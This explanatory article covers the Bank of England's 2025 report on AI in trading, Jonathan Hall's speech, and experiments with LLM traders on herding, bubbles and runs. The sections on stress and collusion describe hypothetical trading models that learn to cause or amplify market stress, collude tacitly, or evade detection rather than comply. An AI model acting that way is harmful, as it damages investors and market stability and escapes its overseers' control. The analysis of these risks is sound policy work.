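# The Bank of England on AI trading, herding and market correlation

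## The April 2025 report and what it claims

On 9 April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a report on artificial intelligence in the financial system. In its discussion of trading, the committee argued that if more firms let AI guide what they buy and sell, they could come to hold similar assets and sell them at the same time in a crisis, which would deepen it. It also raised the possibility that trading models working with little human involvement might learn to profit from market stress, or to collude. In July 2026 the committee used the 2025 report as the framework for new work on AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on their own, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

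Parliament created the FPC through the Financial Services Act 2012, which came into force on 1 April 2013, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). Its main job is to identify, monitor and act to remove or reduce risks to the UK financial system as a whole. Its secondary job is to support the government's economic policy. When the AI report came out, the committee had twelve voting members: the Governor, four deputy governors, one of the Bank's executive directors, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates how financial firms behave) and five members from outside. One of the five was Jonathan Hall, a former investment banker whose speeches on AI trading informed much of the argument about markets.

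Policy of this kind is called macroprudential. Microprudential regulators look after the soundness of single firms, but a set of sound firms can still make an unstable system. For example, it is prudent for a fund to protect itself by selling bonds when their price falls, but if thirty funds do this on the same afternoon, the price falls much further and they all lose. In the report, the Bank of England's committee describes firms in this position as "outcome agnostic from a system perspective", meaning that they lack the information or the incentive to consider how their own selling affects everyone else.

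A *Financial Stability in Focus* report is not binding. According to its opening page, the series gives the FPC's view on specific topics and complements the twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report*. The committee has a statutory duty to publish that main report, and the *Focus* series does not count towards it. The FPC does have binding powers, and it used one at the same April meetings when it kept banks' extra capital requirement for UK exposures at 2%. On AI, it agreed only to monitor and to publish its assessment, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings on 4 and 8 April* (2025).

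The assessment covers AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. The part on markets is about two pages long.

### The argument about markets

Most of those two pages describe a possible future market. In April 2025, firms that trade by algorithm already made wide use of established AI techniques, such as decision trees, to calibrate their algorithms. But the Bank of England said that models that autonomously select what to trade, when and how much did not "yet appear to be in widespread production". The committee thought it likely that firms would bring more advanced AI into trading and investment, but called the speed and scope of the change uncertain.

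The committee first said that greater use of AI "could help increase market efficiency", because prices would take in new information faster, and that investors might earn higher returns. It estimated neither effect. It then noted that a hidden flaw in a model or its data might lead a firm to misjudge its own exposures, and that AI models may cope badly with shocks that have no historical precedent. Both are problems for individual firms, and the committee presented them as reasoning, without citations.

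The argument about the system starts from correlated positions, meaning that different firms' holdings gain and lose value together. Firms can hold correlated positions without owning the same assets. For example, a fund that owns airline shares and a fund that has bet on a falling oil price may both gain when oil gets cheaper and lose when its price jumps. According to the Bank of England, AI-driven strategies "could increase the tendency for market participants to take correlated positions". This could happen if many firms used the same few open-source or vendor models, or the same underlying data. It could also happen if separate teams converged on very similar designs without sharing anything, in which case a wider choice of suppliers would not help.

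For this step, the committee cites only the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which asked market stakeholders about the risks of generative AI and found that herding and market concentration were their top concerns. That is evidence of what people in the industry fear, but the committee gave no measurement of anyone's positions. In its box on trading firms, the committee notes that they tend to build their models in-house, which makes the shared-vendor route less plausible for them but doesn't rule out the others.

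"Herding" has two meanings, and much confusion about AI trading comes from mixing them. In the strict economic sense, a trader herds when she follows others against her own information. For example, she might conclude from her research that she should hold, but sell because she sees everyone else selling. The Bank uses the word more loosely, for any correlated behaviour, including the same response to the same signal. Two models with the same training data might both sell when volatility passes a certain level, without either reacting to the other. The Bank would call this herding, though it doesn't meet the strict definition. Every route to correlated positions that the committee describes is herding only in this looser sense.

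Correlated positions do the most damage when the firms that hold them have borrowed. Leverage is the ratio of a trader's assets to its own capital. A fund with £10 million of its own that borrows £90 million and buys £100 million of gilts (UK government bonds) has leverage of 10. If gilts fall by 5%, the fund loses £5 million, half its capital, and its leverage rises to 19. To get back to 10, it would have to sell £45 million of gilts, nearly half of what it still holds. A fire sale occurs when such forced selling lowers prices and so forces further selling. The Bank of England says that more correlated positions and strategies "could exacerbate the impact of fire-sales".

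This is the best supported of the claims about markets. The committee cited a 2024 speech by Hall for the idea that a market full of autonomous AI traders might absorb information better than a human one but withstand shocks less well. It also cited the system-wide exploratory scenario, in which the Bank studied how banks and other financial firms would react to a severe market shock, including through correlated selling by leveraged firms. That exercise was about leveraged firms in general, and it supports the claim that firms make a shock worse when they sell together. The committee had only the reasoning about models and data, and the IMF's list of worries, to support the separate claim that AI would make firms sell together more often than they already do.

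Hedge funds have since shown that the first proposition can hold without the second. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, some unwound positions they held in common, and hedge funds as a group cut their net borrowing against gilts by 21%, or £19 billion. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), hedge fund deleveraging amplified the rise in UK bond yields. The committee did not link the episode to AI.

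The best-known passage of the 2025 report describes a risk beyond correlated selling. It considers a scenario in which firms give advanced trading models more freedom to act by themselves. The Bank of England suggests that the models "might identify and exploit weaknesses" in other firms' strategies in a way that sets off or amplifies price movements. In the committee's example, a model might learn that periods of stress give it more chances to profit, and might then act to make them more likely. This would require firms to grant the autonomy and a model to find both that stress is profitable and that it has some way to cause it. The passage has no footnote, data or actual case. The closest figure in the report is in an earlier note, which cites a 2024 survey of UK financial firms. Respondents described only 2% of their AI uses, across all of finance, as fully autonomous.

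Hall, a member of the committee, had made a somewhat weaker claim in May 2024, when he said that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024). He described networks that worsen an existing shock, while the model in the report's example also makes a stress more likely to happen.

The report discusses collusion and other market manipulation last. Some models learn while they interact with other models, and people often cannot explain their outputs, so "such adverse behaviours might emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness". Here too, the Bank of England supported its claim only with reasoning. That is a little odd, because Hall's 2024 speech had drawn on academic research into whether such models could collude, and the committee could have cited it.

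The FPC gave some of these claims more weight than others. It said that more advanced AI "could" lead to correlated positions in both the report's executive summary and its short statement on AI in the Bank of England's record of the April meetings. Neither mentions models that profit from stress or models that collude.

### How the press reported it

Many readers first encountered the report through its example of a model that creates crises. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* quoted the example about stress events word for word but left out the preceding sentence, which contains the condition. The article also discussed the "flash crash" of 2010 and the dominance of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which the committee mentions. The newsletter readprocessor wrote of AI "purposely causing chaos". In the OECD's public database of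 AI incidents, the AI-generated summary for *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025) describes how autonomous systems could manipulate markets, "intentionally creating crises to boost profits". The entry classes this as a hazard and notes that no incident has occurred.

These retellings generally kept the word "could", but they tended to lose the condition about autonomy and to describe the models as having intentions. In the markets section, the committee uses the word "intention" only once, to say that the human manager has none. The stronger reading has some basis in the text, since a model that takes actions "actively to increase the likelihood" of stress does sound purposeful. Several readers took this for the main finding, but the committee offered it as an example of what might happen in one scenario.

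Specialist publications were closer to the committee's own emphasis. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* led with herding, also reported the benefits, and left out the crisis-making model. MLex's *AI faces closer scrutiny from Bank of England* (2025) treated the report as a plan for closer monitoring under high uncertainty. Treasury Today (2025), however, singled out market manipulation, alongside data poisoning. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* criticised the Bank in its headline for doing too little.

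### Benefits, existing rules and monitoring

The committee also saw ways in which AI could make markets steadier. Firms that use their data better might manage risk better, so a fall in prices would catch fewer leveraged firms unprepared and might not start a fire sale. The Bank of England took from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, the idea that holdings might become less alike if investment managers use AI to tailor portfolios to each client. The committee was as tentative about these benefits as about the risks ("in principle", "might", "other things equal"), and did not say which effects it expected to be larger. The report therefore leaves open the possibility that AI will make markets less correlated.

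The committee relied first on existing rules for protection. Market conduct regulations prohibit manipulation, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime is meant to hold individuals at financial firms accountable for what happens in their area. The committee added that herding and fire sales are not new risks and that it already tests for them. It had just described a model manipulating markets without its manager wanting or noticing it, but it did not explain how the conduct rules would work in that case. The Bank's position has since moved. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", said Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, at the end of June 2026. Milliken and Seers, reporting for Reuters, took this as the first sign from Breeden that AI might need its own rules. In November the FPC called for safeguards to grow as firms give AI agents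 more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The 2025 report's main commitment was to watch. For financial markets the Bank of England listed these sources:

- the survey on AI that it runs with the FCA, for firms' use of AI in key trading decisions
- market intelligence, meaning what the Bank learns from confidential conversations with market participants, and what supervisors learn from the firms they oversee
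- market data, such as volatility and trends in positions
- outside research and commentary.

If the risks grew, the committee might add reports of AI-related incidents, more structured market intelligence gathering, and system-wide exercises. It acknowledged that AI's effects may not show up promptly in market data because firms use AI as an input to many internal processes. This makes the correlation claim harder to test, since data on positions can show that forty funds hold the same gilts but not whether they chose them because of a shared model or a shared opinion.

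Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected the charge in April 2026, saying that the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations and that its tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank has also continued its survey, with a fourth round in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

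The report hints at one thing the FPC might do about markets besides monitoring them. If AI were to "significantly increase correlations or procyclical decision-making in markets" (procyclical traders sell when prices fall and buy when they rise), the FPC's existing work on leverage outside the banks "may need to be adjusted". The Bank of England did not say how large an increase would count as significant, or what the adjustment would be.

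Leverage is a sensible place to intervene, because a leveraged fund has to sell after a loss whether a person or a model chose its positions. Leverage was also growing when the committee wrote. Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts had risen from £4 billion at the start of 2024 to £61 billion in March 2025, much of it at a small number of funds, according to the Bank of England's record of the April meetings. Hedge fund leverage was still high by historical standards in November 2026, according to that month's *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026).

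## How AI trading could destabilise markets, in theory

Jonathan Hall set out much of the committee's reasoning about markets in a speech at the University of Exeter, eleven months before the committee published the report. In the speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) presented a thought experiment about models that firms might one day build, and said that the risks did not come from "anything I am seeing in the market today". Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets.

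Hall imagined two trading models, each using a deep neural network, a many-layered program that learns from data and is hard to interpret. "Val" estimates an asset's fair value and buys when the market price is lower. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do. If gilts are already cheap but a large pension fund has more to sell, Val would buy, while Flo would sell and push the price further below fair value. Hall worried that a market full of Vals would become too uniform, and that Flos might learn to worsen a crisis or to collude.

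### Correlated trading and fire sales

Suppose that a number of traders each place one net order a day, sometimes to buy and sometimes to sell. The variance of their combined order, which measures how widely the total swings from day to day, is

Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of traders, σ is the standard deviation of one trader's order (roughly its typical size), and ρ is the correlation between any two traders' orders, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Independent traders would produce a variance of Nσ². The rest comes from correlations between pairs of traders. Because 100 traders form 4,950 pairs, even weak correlations can add substantially to the variance.

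Suppose 100 traders each place net orders with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two traders' orders is ρ. If ρ is 0, most of their buying and selling cancels out, and the total has a standard deviation of 10σ. If ρ is 0.2, it is about 46σ. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two firms, raises it to about 14σ.

The formula applies to human traders as much as to models, so AI makes the swings larger only if it raises ρ. Hall expected it to, mostly because investors would move their capital from human traders to Val if Val performed better, and the human traders would leave the market. He had seen this happen in fast trading. Early in his career he raced other traders to respond to US jobs figures, and now, he said, no sensible human expects to make money that way. Once firms agree on the best design for a model, and models can take in all the readable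 data, nobody has a financial incentive to back a different design. Human traders differ partly because each can absorb only some of the information, and Hall thought this limitation makes markets more resilient.

He called this an intuition and said it could be wrong. Models might respond differently if firms trained them on different data or for different time horizons, he said, and AI might well make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later. At another event he said the market would need a mix of trading models to offset the risk, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*.

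Whether forced selling turns into a fire sale depends on how many funds have to sell at once. Suppose funds each have assets of 100 and capital of 10, which gives them leverage of 10. If prices fall by 2%, each fund has assets of 98 and capital of 8. To return to leverage of 10, it has to cut its assets to 80, so it sells 18. Suppose also that every 100 of sales lowers the price by 1%. If only one fund has to sell, its sale lowers the price by 0.18%. It then has to sell about 1.3 more, and any further sales are negligible.

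If ten funds are in this position, they sell 180 between them and the price falls by another 1.8%. This costs each fund 1.44 of its remaining capital, so each sells another 13, which lowers the price by a further 1.3%, and so on. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by more than 6% instead of 2%, and each fund has lost about half its capital. With twelve funds, the first round of forced sales would lower the price by 2.16%, more than the original shock.

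Hall also argued that leverage might rise along with correlation, because a strategy earns less as more capital goes into it, and firms borrow more to keep their returns up. He cited the precedent of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose success in the mid-1990s led funds and banks across the market to hire mathematicians, as well as Hall, a physicist, to find similar trades. The Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998 ended the boom, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue of LTCM.

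The Bank of England found this kind of selling among real firms in its system-wide exploratory scenario, published in November 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a hypothetical shock, then worked out the combined effect of their responses. In the sterling corporate bond market, several kinds of firm planned to sell at once, and there were not enough willing buyers. Some funds also expected extra loans from banks that did not plan to provide them. The gilt market held up better, partly because pension schemes' funds had built larger buffers after the 2022 gilt crisis.

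A fire sale requires borrowing and similar positions, and hedge funds already have both. Their net borrowing in the gilt repo market, where they borrow cash against gilts for short periods, reached about £85 billion in June 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Gilt edged resilience*. It has declined somewhat since July. Leveraged hedge funds also pursue similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets. The Bank of England said in November 2026 that hedge funds had contributed to a rise in French bond yields by cutting their positions, although the effect on gilts was limited.

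This weakens the case against AI somewhat, because ρ does not start from zero. In the example with 100 traders, raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 makes the swings more than four times as large, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 makes them only about a fifth larger. AI could still do damage by raising correlation in a market where leverage is high, but the more than fourfold increase applies only if human traders were independent to begin with.

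Better risk management, one of the benefits that the committee saw in AI, could make the forced sales much smaller. If each fund in the example had started with capital of 20 instead of 10, and so leverage of 5, it would have needed to sell 8 after the same shock instead of 18. A fund that could let its leverage rise to 12.5 would not have had to sell at all. But a firm that measures its risk more accurately might conclude that it can safely borrow more, rather than hold a larger buffer.

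Some safeguards that protect individual firms can also make them sell at the same time. Hall wanted trading models to have internal stop limits, which close a position once losses reach a certain size. But he also pointed out that similar stop-loss practices can trigger correlated selling, and cited flash crashes, in which selling by high-frequency firms sets off more selling. Models that otherwise trade differently may all sell together if they share the same limit and the price reaches it.

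If managers use AI to customise portfolios, as the Financial Stability Board suggested in 2024, this would reduce ρ directly. The argument is plausible for ordinary investors, since a 30-year-old saver and a pensioner have different needs but an adviser may currently sell them the same fund. It applies less to fire sales, because the investors forced to sell after a loss are mostly leveraged funds, whose managers do not tailor portfolios to thousands of clients. Two customised portfolios can also fall together if the same model built both and misjudged a risk they share.

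AI could also destabilise markets by making them move faster, even if it leaves correlation unchanged. Business Quarter reported that in November 2026 the committee warned that widespread use of autonomous agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. Breeden had made a similar point about agents reacting in unison that June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. In the ten-fund example, a buyer with cash could stop the fall after the first round, but might not have time if all the rounds happen within minutes.

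### Profiting from stress

A sudden shift in supply and demand would hurt Val, but Flo could learn to benefit from one. Hall asked why such a model would not then act "to increase the likelihood or size of such an opportunity". In his closing summary, which Reuters quoted, he mentioned only amplifying a shock that has already started, but earlier in the speech he also raised the possibility of a model making one more likely.

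The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose that a model earns G more in a stressed market than in a calm one, and that some action, such as a burst of selling, costs c and raises the probability of stress by Δp. If the firm trains the model only to maximise its average profit, the action pays whenever

Δp × G > c

For example, if G, the gain when stress occurs, is £50 million and the selling costs £200,000, selling is profitable on average if it raises the probability of stress by more than 0.4 percentage points. A model could do this without malice if its reward leaves out the harm to everyone else. Finadium's *BoE's Breeden targets leveraged crowded trades for scrutiny as AI progresses* summarises a speech in which Breeden described such behaviour as "individually rational" but damaging to the system.

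For nearly all traders, Δp is close to zero because their orders are too small to cause stress. This objection is strong in a healthy market but weaker in a fragile one. If the ten leveraged funds start selling only when the price is down by 2%, and it is already down by 1.5%, Flo can trigger their sales by borrowing 50 of the asset and selling it. That pushes the price down by the last 0.5% and causes 180 of forced sales, which lower the price by another 1.8%. Flo then buys back what it sold for a profit of about 0.9 before trading costs. If only one fund had been close to its limit, the profit would have been about 0.09, and trading costs might have wiped it out. A model therefore needs less market power to profit from stress when funds hold correlated, leveraged positions.

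The model would also have to learn that the action works, which is hard when crises are rare. Suppose stress occurs on 1% of trading days and the action raises this to 1.4%. For the difference to be twice its standard error (a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance), a model learning by trial and error would need about 6,000 days with the action and 6,000 without it, nearly 24 years of each. Firms' shortage of crisis data therefore protects against this behaviour, though it makes their models less reliable in other ways.

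Crises are rare, but a model could also learn from smaller, more frequent events. Hall noted that some high-frequency algorithms already place small orders to see how other traders respond. An algorithm that trades every second can run more of these trials in a week than a pension fund could in a century. A firm could also train a model on any number of crises in a simulated market, though what the model learned would be only as reliable as the simulation. A language model trained on accounts of the 1998 crisis may not need trial and error to learn that forced sellers drive prices down.

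A trading model can amplify a shock more easily than it can start one. Once prices are falling, there are fewer buyers to absorb the model's sales, and it may be able to predict who will have to sell next. The version in Hall's summary is therefore more plausible than the committee's example of a model that makes stress more likely.

Human traders have the same incentive, as Hall acknowledged, and the FCA deals with it through the rules on market abuse. A penalty raises c, the cost of the action. If the firm has a 10% chance of being caught and fined £20 million, the expected cost rises from £200,000 to £2.2 million, and the action would have to make stress 4.4 percentage points more likely to break even. But the firm pays the fine, so the model's behaviour changes only if the developers include the fine in the reward or block the action in some other way.

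Hall was cautiously optimistic that they could. He pointed to a 2022 paper in which Anthropic trained a model to follow a written "constitution", and suggested that regulators or trading venues could require Flo's constitution to include their rule books. He also wanted firms to test whether a model complies with the rules or has only learned to avoid getting caught. This matters because a model can halve the expected fine by halving the chance of detection, without doing any less harm. Ordinary testing might miss a model's incentive to amplify shocks, because the incentive could stay hidden until a shock comes. Hall therefore proposed stress tests that search for such incentives, as well as human oversight and a kill switch.

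### Tacit collusion

Flo might also learn tacit collusion, in which competitors keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Suppose two dealers quote prices for the same bond, and each makes money from the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. If both keep their spreads wide, both do well. Either could narrow its spread for a day and take most of the other's customers, but the other would then narrow its own, and both would earn less from then on. This threat can keep both spreads wide.

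Whether the threat works depends on how much a dealer values future profit. Let πC be a dealer's daily profit while both collude, πD its profit on the day it deviates by narrowing its spread, and πN its daily profit once both compete. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of £1 of profit tomorrow. Colluding for ever is worth πC/(1 − δ). Deviating is worth πD on the first day and πN on every later day, or πD + δπN/(1 − δ) in total. Colluding is at least as profitable if

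δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)

For example, if a dealer earns 10 a day by colluding, 16 on the day it deviates and 4 a day under competition, δ has to be at least 6/12, or 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, colluding is worth 100 and deviating only 52. At 0.3, colluding is worth about 14 and deviating about 18, so collusion breaks down. (In a footnote, Hall wrote that cooperation is better "unless the discount factor is very high". He seems to have meant heavy discounting of the future, which is a low δ in this formula.)

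Fast trading makes this condition easy to meet, because the punishment can come within seconds and money loses almost no value in that time. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning usually chooses δ directly, and the prospect of later punishment would not affect a model with a δ of 0. But firms have a good reason not to choose 0, because a model trained only on immediate rewards would trade badly in other ways, such as by selling a large position all at once.

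Other conditions are harder to satisfy. As the number of dealers grows, each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and has more to gain by deviating. If a deviating dealer can take the whole market for a day and competition then drives profits to zero, two dealers need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten need 0.9. New dealers can also enter and undercut everyone. The dealers need to notice when someone deviates, and in many markets they can see prices move but not who moved them. They might treat a large price move as a sign of deviation and start competing, but in a noisy market they would sometimes punish each other when nobody had deviated. Even so, noise may not be enough to prevent collusion. In the academic simulations that Hall cited, AI traders reached similar profits when noise was high by learning to trade too cautiously.

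Competition law is hard to apply to this behaviour because it is aimed at agreement between firms. UK law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. A firm that independently decides to match a rival's prices has generally done neither. If two models arrive at wide spreads by trial and error, investigators may find no messages between the firms and no employee who knew what the models were doing.

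The rules on market abuse fit somewhat better. Criminal offences such as misleading the market depend on what a person knew, intended or was reckless about. The civil rules also cover trading that gives a false or misleading signal, whether or not anyone meant it to, so they could apply to a model that places orders it will not carry out. But a dealer quoting a wide spread misleads nobody, because the offer is genuine even though the price is bad.

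Hall's solution was to hold the trading manager responsible. If a manager chooses a complex model over a simpler one and the difference between them causes a problem, he said, "that difference is the manager's responsibility". This settles who answers for a breach, which helps with the stress-seeking model. With tacit collusion, however, it may be unclear whether anyone has broken a rule.

Collusion can threaten financial stability as well as harm customers, because it can reduce liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price. In the simulations Hall cited, collusion lowered liquidity and made prices less informative. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall returned to these risks in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could threaten liquidity provision, collude and amplify volatility.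 If liquidity were half as good in the example of the ten leveraged funds, every 100 of sales would lower the price by 2% instead of 1%. The first round of forced sales would then lower the price by 3.6%, and the second by 5.2%.

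## What experiments with AI traders have found

The simulations of collusion that Hall cited are among a growing number of experiments in which researchers replace human traders with AI agents. Some agents start with no information about markets and learn by trial and error, usually through a simple method called Q-learning. Others are large language models (LLMs), which take a description of the market and return a decision. Most of the LLMs in these studies are older than those available to firms in late 2026.

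### Herding

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve gave LLMs a herding test that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run on 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one at a time, and each sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50, and a market maker updates it after each trade. In every round the traders state what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. After a run of purchases, a trader who would buy in both cases is herding in the strict sense, and one who would sell in both cases is a contrarian.

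Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They ran four sessions with each model, and all eight agents in a session used the same model.

In the first version of the test, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price fully reflects each trade and traders do best by following their own signals. In the second version, the market maker thinks that most trades are probably uninformed, so the price moves too slowly and herding can be profitable. According to the model's formulas, two purchases in a row raise the price only to about 58. A trader who knows that the buyers were probably informed should value the asset at about 69 even after a bad signal, and so should buy.

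| Choice | People, first version | LLMs, first version | People, second version | LLMs, second version | LLMs told when to herd, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing after the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Do nothing whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
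| Trade against the signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% | 0% |

The LLMs followed their signals more often than the professionals did, and they never herded unless the researchers told them when to. In the first version, when they ignored their signals and traded anyway, they were always contrarian. The professionals sometimes herded, though they too were more often contrarian.

The LLMs avoided herding partly by mistake. In the first version, two purchases raise the price to about 84. An agent that considers only its own good signal values the asset at 70 and sells, although the signal and the two purchases together make it worth about 93. Hansen and Lee examined the agents' explanations and found that nearly two thirds valued the asset from the signal alone. In the second version, herding was the best choice in 37% of decisions, but the LLMs did not herd in any of them.

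Whenever herding was optimal, Hansen and Lee told the agents so and named the trade to make. This guidance was more specific than their paper suggests when it says that agents herd when guided to maximise profit. With the guidance, agents in the second version herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82%, and Nova Pro still never herded. In a separate test, the researchers told agents to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits, and this hardly changed their behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on trading profits would learn to herd without being told to. Firms would have a reason to train for it, since the guidance raised the average expected profit in the second version from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

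Following one's own signal also does little to prevent correlated trading if everyone gets the same signal. If the asset is worthless and eight agents follow independent signals, on average 5.6 of them will sell and 2.4 will buy. If they all read the same news story in the same way, they will all buy or all sell, even though none is copying another. In one variation, Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual convention. Claude 3.5 then made the wrong trade in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 did about as well as before. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make traders' reactions more diverse, but that would require agents with different information or different ways of reading it.

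### Correlated orders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this looser kind of correlated behaviour. They gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios and subtracted the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's fundamental value. The remaining parts still moved together, with an average correlation of nearly 0.5. With this correlation, the total orders of 100 traders would swing about seven times as widely as if the traders acted independently.

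Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, while pairs from the same company were not detectably more correlated than other pairs. This supports the committee's suggestion that separate teams might converge on similar models, but the evidence is limited. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and many of those pairs share a model. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes random variation that would make real orders less alike. Because the scenarios included price trends and analysts' views, some of the correlation may be a sensible response to the same information.

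*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study with a similar result. Ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7.

Correlated orders can help a market if the traders are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market where an asset's value jumps from 100 to 120 and later falls to 90. They mixed traders who place random orders with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and gave the LLMs a noisy estimate of the asset's value. The price followed the value more closely as the share of LLMs increased. When all the traders were LLMs, the average error in the price was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

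The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With only LLMs in the market, the average error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Sonnet, the most capable model, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The commentary was extreme, since it was unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value. Still, the pattern resembles Hall's prediction that the market would take in information better but cope worse when something unusual happens.

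### Bubbles

Prices can also drift from fundamental value without false news. Early evidence suggested that LLMs would make this rarer. According to Hansen and Lee, Henning and colleagues (2025) had LLMs trade in a laboratory market and found that they usually priced the asset near its fundamental value. But the LLMs knew the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate what the asset was worth.

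Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs and found much more variety. In their market, six agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price is the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05 for 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so optimistic forecasts almost come true.

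When people played this game in an earlier experiment, five of six groups produced bubbles. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini and the open-weight models Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think produced bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues think bubbles came from models of middling ability, which could extrapolate a trend but did not settle on the fundamental value.

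Results from mixed markets make it less clear that bubbles will disappear as models improve. When the researchers put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the six produced bubbles on their own. In another test, they put a single Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. The Gemini agent first forecast 60, then switched to predicting the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the market more volatile. GPT-5 Mini, in the same position, followed the trend more cautiously, earned 320 points per period and made the market calmer.

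The Gemini agent resembled Hall's Flo, which profits by anticipating other traders. But the agent earned its points for accurate forecasts, so the experiment did not test whether it would enlarge a bubble on purpose.

Ross and colleagues think a more varied population of models would be safer, but Saxena and colleagues made a market less predictable by mixing models. Both could be right. Variety helps if models make independent errors around the correct value, but it may not help if some models chase trends and the others learn to join them.

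### Runs

In a run, investors have to guess what other investors will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates investors who can either redeem their shares in a mutual fund early or stay. The more investors redeem, the worse it is to stay. Everyone should redeem if the fund's investments are very weak and stay if they are very strong. In between, each investor should do what the others do.

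The Q-learning investors estimate what each action earns and, after each round, move the estimate part of the way towards the latest result. They usually choose the action with the higher estimate and occasionally try the other at random. When there was no risk of default, they coordinated well, all staying if the investments were above a certain quality and all redeeming if they were below it. In theory, adding a risk of default should not have mattered to investors who care only about average returns, but when the researchers added one, the Q-learning investors began to redeem far too often, even when the investments were strong.

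Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". Suppose an algorithm estimates that staying earns 100 and redeeming earns 90, and it moves its estimates a fifth of the way towards each new result. If the fund defaults once and staying earns nothing, its estimate for staying falls to 80. The algorithm then redeems, and because it now rarely stays, it rarely gets the good returns that would correct that estimate.

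The LLM investors reasoned about average returns, and the risk of default hardly affected them. But in the middle range, even with identical instructions, they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed. They agreed more closely when each received slightly different private information about the investments, because this helped them form similar beliefs about one another.

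The Q-learning result is good evidence that algorithms can sell together without copying each other, though the researchers had given every investor the same learning method. The LLM result suggests the opposite, and seems to conflict with the Federal Reserve experiment, in which agents built on Claude 3.5 all made the same error. The difference probably comes from the task. Valuing an asset from one signal has a single correct answer, which similar models may get right or wrong together, but predicting what other investors will do in the middle range does not.

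### Collusion and manipulation

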